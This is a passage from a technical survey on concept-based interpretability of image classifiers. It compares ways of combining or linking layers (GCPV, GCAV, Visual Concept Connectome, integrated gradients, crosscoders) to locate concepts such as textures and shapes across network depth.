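This second possibility is quite likely because the method fits each layer's vector separately. Joining the vectors can average out some of the fitting errors, so even a concept that stays the same from layer to layer could show a small gain. Joining two vectors from the same layer, fitted to slightly different outlines of the same object, would show how much of the gain comes from this averaging.

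Of the three layers, only layer 10 appears alone. If layer 20 alone scored 0.907, adding layer 10 would bring no benefit. Some other layer might do even better. In their later LoCE study, Mikriukov and colleagues clustered vectors from single layers of YOLOv5, and layer 14 gave a purity of 0.43, against 0.35 for layer 6 and 0.31 for layer 20. These figures are lower than those for GCPV partly because the study had to separate 19 categories, but their order suggests that layer 14 would have been a strong competitor.

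The added layers aren't typical of a convolutional classifier either. YOLOv5 has several branches, and Mikriukov and colleagues deliberately chose layers near where these merge. Layer 16, for example, stacks feature maps from different depths, and layer 17 processes the result. Layer 17 therefore already combines information from several layers. A gain from adding it could come from information in much earlier layers or from the way the network combines them.

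The test may also underestimate the value of the extra layers because GCPV starts every weight at 1. In the LoCE study, vectors that started at 1 reached an IoU of only 0.16 in layer 17 and 0.21 in layer 20, the two layers that GCPV added, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for vectors that started at 0. GCPV fit its vectors with a different formula and trained for 200 rounds instead of 50, so they may have matched the objects much better. If they didn't, well-fitted vectors from the same layers might have helped more.

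GCPV fits a separate mask to each layer, so a three-layer vector yields three masks, which the analyst can view separately or average. The experiment therefore can't show whether combining several layers outlines a horse more accurately than using the best single layer. Islam and colleagues' multi-stage read-outs of silhouettes are a closer test of this.

The work's 2025 journal version, which introduces LoCE, contains no multi-layer experiments. It mentions combining layers only as a topic for future research and describes two ways to do so. One is GCPV's method of joining separately fitted vectors. The other is to stack the activation maps first and fit one vector to the whole stack, which would be a true joint probe. Mikriukov and colleagues expect merging layers to give more precise explanations.

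### Classifying images from all layers

Research on transfer learning, which reuses a trained network for a new task, has tested combined layers more thoroughly. The usual way to do this with little compute is to train a linear probe on the last layer. Fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, takes more compute but works better. In *Head2Toe*, Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022) suspected that fine-tuning works better partly because it uses information in intermediate layers that the later layers discard.

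A probe trained on features selected from all the network's layers matched fine-tuning on average on the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, a collection of varied image tasks, while using at least a hundred times less training compute and storage. It did better than fine-tuning on the tasks that differed most from the original training data.

So intermediate layers contain features that are useful for new tasks and hard to read from the last layer. But the method uses many layers at once, so its success doesn't show whether any one task needs more than one of them. If a task about surface patterns needed only an early layer and a task about object categories needed only a late one, a classifier with access to all layers would still do well on both.

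A method that combines layers can outperform the last layer before the output just because it includes a better layer, even if combining them adds nothing. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) makes this explanation more plausible. It trains classifiers on individual layers and tests them on images that differ systematically from the training images. A classifier trained on one intermediate layer often generalised substantially better than one trained on the last layer, even when it had seen no examples of the new kind of image.

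Even "the best single layer" is ambiguous, because a layer can contain several steps. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) compares probes at different points inside each layer of vision and language transformers. Choosing the best layer and step together improved accuracy substantially more than choosing the best layer while always probing the same step. If combining several layers seems to beat the output of any single layer, that gain could disappear when compared with a probe at the right step inside one layer. The same problem arises in a ResNet, whose blocks each contain several convolutions.

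*Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them* (2025) trains one classifier on features from all the blocks of frozen vision models. Restricting it to the last six blocks lowered the average score from 73.8% to 69.1%. The drop was largest, from 56.5% to 47.3%, for "structured" tasks, which typically include counting objects and judging their position. The earlier blocks evidently supply something useful for these tasks. As with Head2Toe, it is unclear whether a task needs early and late blocks together or would do just as well with the right early block.

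### When layers make different mistakes

*Vertical Fusion* (2026) tests whether the layers of vision transformers fail on different images, by training a separate probe on each layer and calculating

c_ℓ = P(probe on layer ℓ is right | probe on the last layer is wrong).

It then measures how evenly these corrections are distributed over the layers. The more even the distribution, the more of the last layer's errors the intermediate layers could correct (correlation 0.87). This suggests that the ability to correct errors often lies in several layers rather than in one particularly good one.

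However, achieving such figures would require always knowing which layer to trust. If eleven intermediate probes each had an independent 10% chance of being right when the last layer is wrong, at least one of them would be right in 69% of these cases. Following any one probe would fix only 10% of them.

*DDxBasis* (2026), a method for explaining medical image classifiers, shows how hard it is to exploit such differences. It attaches a classifier to each of an encoder's 12 layers. For 95.9% of skin images, at least one of the 12 was right. But to benefit from this, one needs a rule for merging their answers, and the study compared several, choosing or fitting them on a separate validation set:

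- using only the layer that scored best on the validation images
- averaging the probabilities from all layers
- fitting a weight for each layer
- adding layers one at a time as long as they helped
- training a further classifier on the scores of all the layers

None of these rules reliably beat adding the 12 layers' scores with equal weights. Adding layers one at a time scored 0.2 points higher than the equal-weight sum on chest images but 0.2 to 1.5 points lower on the other four datasets, and the remaining rules never beat that sum.

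This is closer to a fair test than most of the comparisons above because the rules include using the best single layer. On all five datasets, using every layer was at least as good as using a single layer chosen on separate images. This doesn't prove that the layers hold different components of a diagnosis, since adding up 12 imperfect classifiers can also cancel out their individual errors. *DDxBasis* is also built around the equal-weight sum, because that rule lets the method split a diagnosis into contributions from all the layers.

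*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) reports a similar pattern for detecting images unlike those a network was trained on. A single intermediate layer rarely beat the final one, and most networks did best near the end. But in CLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, adding the scores of intermediate layers to the final layer's consistently reduced false alarms. The method trains no new weights, so a larger probe can't explain the improvement, but it could come from less noisy scores rather than from information the final layer lacks.

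Much of this evidence comes from transformers and may not carry over to convolutional networks, where each unit in an early layer takes input from only a small patch of the image. The tasks also test classification as a whole, so a gain in recognising skin diseases could reflect texture, shape, colour or any mixture of them.

### Designing a fair comparison

To test whether combining layers helps detect a concept such as "striped" or "horse-shaped", an analyst could first probe each of ResNet-50's 16 blocks alone, along with the main steps inside them. The combination has to beat the best score from these probes. If it is compared only with the last block, or with one of the layers it includes, it can appear to help even when another single layer does just as well.

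Layers need to be chosen on different images from those used for the final comparison. A network with 16 blocks has only 16 single blocks to probe, but 120 pairs and 560 sets of three. If the analyst tries them all on the same test images, the best of the 560 sets will probably look better than the best single block through luck alone. To remove this advantage, the analyst can choose the best block and the best combination on validation images, then compare the two once on new images.

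Probe capacity is harder to equalise. A probe on the averaged maps of stages 2 and 4 has 2,560 weights, while a probe on stage 4 alone has 2,048. One remedy is to compress both inputs to the same number of values, say 256, by keeping the directions in which the activations vary most. The joint probe still benefits from the extra nonlinear steps between the two stages, so the comparison with an untrained later layer remains necessary.

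The scale of each layer can affect clustering as much as it affects a probe. A fair comparison should give every layer the same total variance, use the same number of clusters throughout, and check whether the result changes when one layer is given more weight. If a "striped" cluster appears only under one particular weighting, it reflects that weighting more than the network.

Resolution needs different treatment for texture and shape. For texture, the analyst can average stage 2's maps over squares of 4 by 4 cells, which reduces them to the 7 by 7 grid of stage 4. If stage 2 still improves the probe for stripes, the finer grid can't be the reason. For a silhouette, averaging would remove some of the information being tested, because the exact position of the edge is part of the shape. It makes more sense to keep the fine grid and score the object's interior and edge separately. An improvement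 only at the edge would suggest that the early layer supplies precise positions, while an improvement in the interior would suggest that it also helps to tell which parts of the image belong to the horse.

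## Merging layers into one concept vector or mapping the links between them

Joining the activations of several layers gives an analyst more information, but it doesn't determine which layer's TCAV score to trust when the scores conflict. Researchers have dealt with such conflicts either by merging the layers' vectors so that the scores agree, or by keeping a separate set of concepts for each layer and measuring how the concepts in one layer contribute to those in the next.

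### From many vectors to one

He and colleagues merge the layers into one concept vector, which they call the Global Concept Activation Vector (GCAV). They start with ordinary CAVs for textures such as "striped", using 50 Broden images per texture and ten different sets of 50 random photographs. Because these CAVs differ in size from layer to layer, the four-step method first translates them into codes of equal length.

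1. Compress the vectors. Each layer gets its own autoencoder, a pair of small networks. The encoder turns a CAV into a code of 4,096 numbers (2,048 for ResNet50V2), and the decoder turns the code back into a CAV. Training makes the rebuilt CAV point in the same direction as the original.
2. Align the codes. The encoders know nothing of each other, so "striped" may have unrelated codes in two layers. A further network learns to adjust the codes until those for the same concept are close together.
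3. Fuse them. An attention module, which learns how much weight to give each layer's code, combines the aligned codes. Their average is the GCAV.
4. Decode the result. Each layer's decoder turns the GCAV into a vector for that layer, and the analyst calculates TCAV scores with these vectors as usual.

For the second step, He and colleagues use contrastive learning, which pulls matching examples together and pushes others apart. The loss for one pair of codes is

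loss = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / (exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(sim(z, z⁻)/τ)) ].

Here z and z⁺ are codes for the same concept from two layers, and each z⁻ is the code of a CAV that separates one set of random images from another. sim is the cosine of the angle between two codes, and τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. A second term, with three times the weight, keeps each adjusted code close to the original.

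The third step has a different loss:

loss = 3 × variance of the TCAV scores across layers + (1 − cosine similarity to the vectors before fusion).

The first term makes the scores agree, and the second stops the merged vectors from drifting too far from the concept.

Despite its name, GCAV still produces a different vector for each layer, though the decoders build all of these vectors from a shared code. Training does not check whether moving activations along an earlier layer's vector shifts the later layer's activations along that layer's own vector. GCAV therefore makes the scores more consistent but does not make the vectors layer consistent, which Nicolson and colleagues showed to be nearly impossible in a nonlinear network.

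### What merging does to the scores

He and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers with three textures for each of three classes. The spread of scores across layers, measured by the standard deviation, fell in all 27 cases. These are the results for zebras:

| Network | Texture | Mean score before | Mean score after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.463 | 0.373 | 0.218 | 0.019 |
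| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.783 | 0.699 | 0.185 | 0.042 |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.503 | 0.232 | 0.027 |
| ResNet50V2 | Dotted | 0.470 | 0.479 | 0.063 | 0.046 |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.073 | 0.050 |
| ResNet50V2 | Zigzagged | 0.578 | 0.597 | 0.051 | 0.049 |
| MobileNetV2 | Dotted | 0.484 | 0.408 | 0.130 | 0.021 |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.145 | 0.017 |
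| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.618 | 0.628 | 0.095 | 0.031 |

The smaller spread is weak evidence that the merged scores are better, because the method is trained to reduce it. Most of the improvement comes from the fusion step, which contains the variance term. For "dotted" in GoogLeNet, the spread was 0.052 without the alignment step and 0.297 without the fusion step, which is higher than with the original CAVs.

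A vector's scores can also be stable without being informative about the class, as when it scores 0.5 in every layer. When He and colleagues removed the terms that keep the merged vectors close to the originals, the scores for "striped" collapsed to about 0.5 in every layer.

In GoogLeNet, the merged scores separate relevant textures from irrelevant ones. "Striped" stays well above 0.5, while "zigzagged" falls to about 0.5 and "dotted" falls below it. The gap between "striped" and "zigzagged" grows from 0.136 to 0.196.

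After merging, "striped" and "zigzagged" have the same score in ResNet50V2, 0.597. Little was lost, since the original scores differed by only 0.015, but merging didn't help distinguish the two patterns either. In MobileNetV2, "zigzagged" scores higher than "striped" both before and after merging. The original difference was about a seventh of the typical spread between layers, so an analyst would have had good reason to ignore it. After merging, the difference is slightly larger than the typical spread, which makes a doubtful ranking look much firmer.

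Merging weakens the distinction between textures more clearly for the honeycomb class. In MobileNetV2, it lowered the score of "honeycombed" for this class from 0.572 to 0.511 and raised the score of "stratified", a pattern of layers, from 0.474 to 0.508. The contrastive loss may contribute to such results because it compares each texture's code with random codes but never with another texture's code. Only the terms that preserve the original vectors help to keep two textures apart.

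He and colleagues argue that if a concept's score is stable across layers, analysts don't have to choose a layer arbitrarily. In GoogLeNet's "mixed4e" layer, for example, all three textures scored high for zebras, so an analyst who picked that layer would have wrongly concluded that dots were important. The researchers also made GoogLeNet heatmaps for three textures, and the one for "striped" extended into the sky with the original vectors but was more concentrated on the zebra's body with the merged ones. In a robustness test, an attack designed to make "dotted" look important in one GoogLeNet layer raised the concept's score there from 0.52 to 0.96 with ordinary CAVs, but only from 0.38 to 0.49 with GCAV.

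The case for merging is reasonable if the disagreement between layers comes from noise or from one badly fitted vector. But a contradiction can also mean that the vectors represent different things. In the melanoma network of Nicolson and colleagues, two layers gave opposite results for rulers, which was a reason to draw no conclusion. A merged score would have replaced those results with a single, stable number. Analysts who use GCAV should therefore report the original scores as well.

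### The Visual Concept Connectome

In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) keep the layers separate and draw a graph of the connections between them. The name comes from neuroscience, where a connectome is a map of the brain's connections. Each graph covers one class, such as "tow truck", and building it requires about 50 images of that class but no concept labels.

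The method first divides each image into segments. It groups positions with similar activations in the last chosen layer, then splits each of these segments using the activations of the layer below, and so on down the layers. For example, it might separate a truck from the road using a late layer, and the truck's wheels from its body using an earlier one.

Next, the method finds concepts in each layer. It blanks out everything in an image except one segment, enlarges that segment to full image size and runs it through the network up to that layer. It then averages the activation maps and clusters the results for all segments with k-means. Finally, it removes the smaller clusters and treats each remaining cluster centre as a concept, which a person can name by looking at the cluster's segments.

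Finally, Kowal and colleagues adapt TCAV to measure the connection between two concepts. They fit a CAV, v, for the earlier concept and take the segments that belong to the later one. If a is a segment's activations in the early layer, f the part of the network between the layers and q the later concept's cluster centre, the distance to the later concept is

D = ‖f(a) − q‖.

The connection's weight is the share of segments for which a small step along v reduces D. A weight of 0.8 between "wheel" and "wheel on the road" would mean that a step towards "wheel" brings 80% of the "wheel on the road" segments closer to that concept's centre. A significance test removes connections whose weight could be due to the choice of random images.

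A graph with four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute, and one with every layer about 36 hours.

### How far the graph can be trusted

Kowal and colleagues checked the three steps separately. In ResNet-50, the average segment grew from 4.2% of the image at stage 1 to 47.9% at stage 4, in line with the growing receptive field. Some growth was inevitable because the method cuts every early segment out of a later one. Segments also grew in a vision transformer, from 10.0% to 54.1%, although its early layers can already use the whole image. Segment size is therefore poor evidence of the size of the network's own concepts.

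To test the concepts, the researchers subtracted one concept's direction from the activations in each of four layers. Across 50 ImageNet classes and several networks, accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. So the directions affect the output, which a probe alone can't show. But in a layer with hundreds of channels, a random direction will usually have little to do with the class, so random directions are a weak baseline.

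To check the connection weights, they averaged the weights along all the paths from each concept to the class. Concepts with higher averages tended to have segments that produced a higher total score for the class. This supports the weights, but the total also depends on how many segments a concept has.

The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* gives averages for ResNet-50:

| Stage | Concepts per class | Average weight of connections to the next level |
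|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 0.92 |

Kowal and colleagues report that, across networks, early layers have many weak concepts and late layers have a few strong ones. They suggest that early layers hold colours and textures that many classes share, while the last layer mostly separates foreground from background. The number of concepts declines partly because the method produces more and smaller segments in early layers and prunes the clusters differently in each layer.

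The jump in weight at stage 4 is harder to interpret. The last connection leads to the class itself, so its weight is an ordinary TCAV score. At the end of a ResNet-50, that score can only be 0 or 1 for any one vector, so the average of 0.92 means that roughly nine in ten vectors point towards the class, not that each has a strong influence. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP averages only 0.63 at this point. The supplement suggests that the ImageNet network combines concepts less at the end. But CLIP's version replaces the final averaging with an attention layer, which allows scores between 0 and 1, and this could explain much of the difference.

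### Textures, parts and objects along the graph

The individual graphs illustrate how concepts combine. In VGG16's graph for tow trucks, oriented patterns and the colour brown in the first layer feed a concept of green and brown lines in the second. Much deeper in the network, "wheel" and "asphalt" feed "wheel on the road". In GoogLeNet's graph for jays, colours and bird parts from an early layer contribute to larger bird parts in the middle, and these contribute to separate concepts for blue jays and other jays near the end.

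Kowal and colleagues also found that ResNet-50 and VGG16 had fewer low-level concepts when trained on Stylized ImageNet or with a method that changes the colours of the training images. This is some of the more direct evidence that the early part of the graph contains textures and colours. It seems to conflict with the neuron counts of Islam and colleagues, which barely changed in the first stages after stylized training. Those counts used channel averages and may have been too crude to show the change.

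The graphs can help explain mistakes. When a ResNet-50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, the wheels and handlebars matched concepts from the tricycle graph, but the folding hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from stage 2 onwards. An analyst looking only at stage 4 would have missed the earlier rickshaw matches.

A graph for one class can't show whether another class uses the same concept, though. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) also criticises the method for not fully showing which components of the network represent each concept. A cluster centre for "wheel", for example, is a list of channel averages, and the graph doesn't identify which filters are responsible for the concept.

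### Generalized integrated gradients

In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) build one set of concepts for each layer of ResNet-50, covering all of ImageNet, to follow concepts across classes. They take the activations at a single position in each of 50,000 photographs, favoring positions that contribute to the output so that sky and grass don't dominate. They then use k-means to group these activations into eight times as many clusters as the layer has channels.

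There are 2,048 concepts at stage 1 and 16,384 at stage 4, where the average cluster has only three members, so some of these "concepts" may be little more than individual pictures. The method describes the activations at each position as a weighted sum of a few cluster centres.

Generalized integrated gradients then measure how much an early concept contributes to a later one. The calculation scales the early layer's activations from zero up to their actual values and follows the effect on the later layer. For early concept i at one position, with coefficient u, the contribution is

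contribution = u × average of ∂S/∂u along the way,

where S measures how strongly the later activations point in the later concept's direction. Adding up the contributions from all positions gives the strength of the connection. While the weights in a connectome count how often a step helps, these contributions also measure how much it helps.

A small example shows why the average matters. Suppose stripes s and outline o are both 1, and a later unit computes ReLU(s + o − 1), so it responds only when both are present. As s and o increase together from 0 to 1, the gradient for each is 0 until the halfway point and 1 after it, so the average gradient is 0.5. Stripes and outline therefore each get half the credit for the unit's output of 1. Using only the gradient at the end would give each full credit, for a total of 2.

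A unit that computes min(1, s + o), for which either feature is enough, produces the same numbers. Its gradient is 1 up to the halfway point and 0 afterwards, so each feature again gets 0.5. But removing the stripes would turn off the first unit and make no difference to the second. The strength of a connection therefore doesn't show whether the later concept needs the early one.

### Testing the contributions

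Kim, Han and colleagues also remove concepts to test their method. They delete the early layer's concepts one by one, starting with the largest contribution, and measure how quickly the later concept weakens. They also start with an empty layer and add the concepts in the same order. Using 20 images and six blocks of ResNet-50, they found that the later concept fell and rose much faster in this order than in random order. When they added concepts, the later concept sometimes became stronger than in the original image, because the concepts that suppress it were added last.

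*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) reports a more demanding test than comparison with a random order. On 100 images, and with a slightly different measure of the later concept, integrated gradients identified the influential concepts better than the other attribution methods tested. This supports the method's ranking of the connections, at least on average.

The concepts in the same study only approximate each layer's activations, with a relative error between 0.37 at stage 1 and 0.69 at stage 3. The graph therefore leaves out roughly 13% to 47% of the activations, measured by squared length. If information about a fine texture is in the missing part, the graph's connections can't show it.

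Kim, Han and Kwak compared k-means with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of directions and describe each set of activations with only a few of them. At stages 1 to 3, the sparse autoencoders had errors between 1.25 and 1.90, which is worse than replacing the activations with zeros (an error of 1). At stage 4, they did slightly better than k-means, so the best way to extract concepts may differ between a network's early and late layers.

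The examples from both studies lead from simple features to objects. "Red" in an early layer contributes to "bird chest" in a later one, which contributes to the class "house finch", although red covers only a small part of the picture. Two kinds of bird share a concept the researchers call "round head", which also responds to a girl's head. In a picture of a tiger cat, "striped feline face" and "striped feline legs" feed a shared "striped feline" concept, which supports both "tiger cat" and "tiger".

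The tiger cat is the most relevant case for texture and shape. By this point the network seems to have combined the stripes with parts of the animal, as one would expect if late layers merge textures into evidence for a class. However, a person named these concepts after looking at the nearest examples, and nobody tested whether the "striped feline" concept would respond to a cat without stripes. The printed graphs also show only about five to eight concepts per layer out of thousands.

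A late concept may depend on many weak connections that such a graph omits. *FaCT* (2025) breaks a late concept's activation down into an exact sum of contributions from earlier concepts. In one example, an early "Curve" concept contributes only 2.9% of the activation of a late "Wheel" concept, even though a curve is an obvious part of a wheel.

*ConceptFlow* (2025) reports a similar progression in convolutional networks. "Vertical stroke" and "curve" lead to "cornered shape" and then to the digit 7. In a network that recognises animals, "black" and "furry" lead to "tail" and "claw" and eventually to "seal". Low-level concepts receive less of the flow in deeper layers. Late layers may still hold the information about fur, since probes for textures often do best there.

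### Dictionaries shared across layers

In all these graphs, each layer has its own concepts. If "striped" stays the same from stage 2 to stage 4, it appears as three separate nodes that a person has to recognise as one concept. A dictionary shared across layers could do this automatically.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the basic idea of a sparse dictionary. It approximates activations a as Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a code with few non-zero entries. A crosscoder extends this to several layers by using one code for all of them:

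a₁ ≈ D₁z, a₂ ≈ D₂z, …, a_L ≈ D_Lz.

An entry of z that stands for stripes, for example, has a direction in every layer, and training fits these directions jointly. GCAV also derives a vector for each layer from a single code, but it starts from separately fitted CAVs and rewards agreement between their scores. A crosscoder has to reproduce the layers' actual activations, so it is less able to make the layers look alike.

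*fmxcoders* (2026) found that the length of a concept's direction in each layer is a misleading guide to where the concept is. In standard crosscoders, these lengths are fairly even across the layers, but each entry of the code depends on only one or two layers on average, so entries that look distributed can be almost local. The paper attributes this to the design, which gives every layer its own weights with nothing to link them, and proposes a version that ties the layers together.

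Work on image networks has so far come close to this idea without quite testing it on a convolutional classifier's layers:

- *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) fits a shared dictionary to InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet. But it shares the code between rotated and reflected versions of an image at one layer, not between layers.
- *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) trains sparse codes whose entries contribute directly to the outputs of later layers, so the links are part of the model. Replacing a few late layers of a vision transformer with these codes hardly affected its performance, but replacing all layers at all positions did. Codes restricted to single layers performed about as well, so the advantage is in the visible links, not in accuracy.
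- Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, fit a separate dictionary to each layer and look for features that are active on the same images.

The matching problem that Järve and colleagues describe would affect convolutional networks too. If a feature stops responding when they apply one layer's dictionary to another layer, it may have disappeared, split in two or changed direction. They therefore also search the other layer's own dictionary and keep the better match. This allows for changes of direction, but it could still match two concepts that merely occur together. For example, "striped" in an early layer and "zebra" in a late one would match well in a collection where most striped things are zebras.

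A crosscoder for a convolutional network would also have to match layers with grids of different sizes, either by averaging the early maps or by enlarging the late ones.

### Kept, refined and divided concepts

How much each approach reveals depends on how the concept changes with depth. The table shows the expected results for three of the patterns described earlier.

| Pattern | Merged vector | Links between layers | Shared dictionary |
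|---|---|---|---|
| Kept: the same information stays readable | Loses little, because the layers agree anyway | Shows a chain of similar concepts under separate names | Can represent the chain as one entry |
| Refined: the concept gets easier to read | Gives an early, rough version and the finished one the same name | Shows which early concepts the late one builds on | May split the concept into several entries |
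| Divided: different layers make different components readable | Blends the components and hides where each came from | Shows the components only if the network combines them | Can list the components separately, unless they usually occur together |

GCAV works best for a concept that stays the same across layers, because averaging then reduces noise without mixing different things. Cars are a harder case, because Nicolson and colleagues found that car vectors from early layers seemed to represent boxes, while those from late layers seemed to represent whole sections of cars. GCAV would treat both as "car" and make their scores more similar, whereas a graph could show boxes contributing to cars.

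Graphs can also miss divided concepts. In the earlier worked example, a joint probe could detect "striped and horse-shaped" by combining stripes from the first layer with the outline from the second. A graph of that network would show links from the two local cues to the outline but none from the stripes, because the network drops them. The graph would correctly show that the network never uses the combination, but not that a probe could detect it.

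A strong link between layers can even be evidence against a concept being divided among them. If scales at stage 1 contribute heavily to "snake" at stage 4, then information about the scales has reached stage 4 in some form, as one would expect if the network refines the concept. Testing whether stage 4 alone is enough would still require a joint probe.
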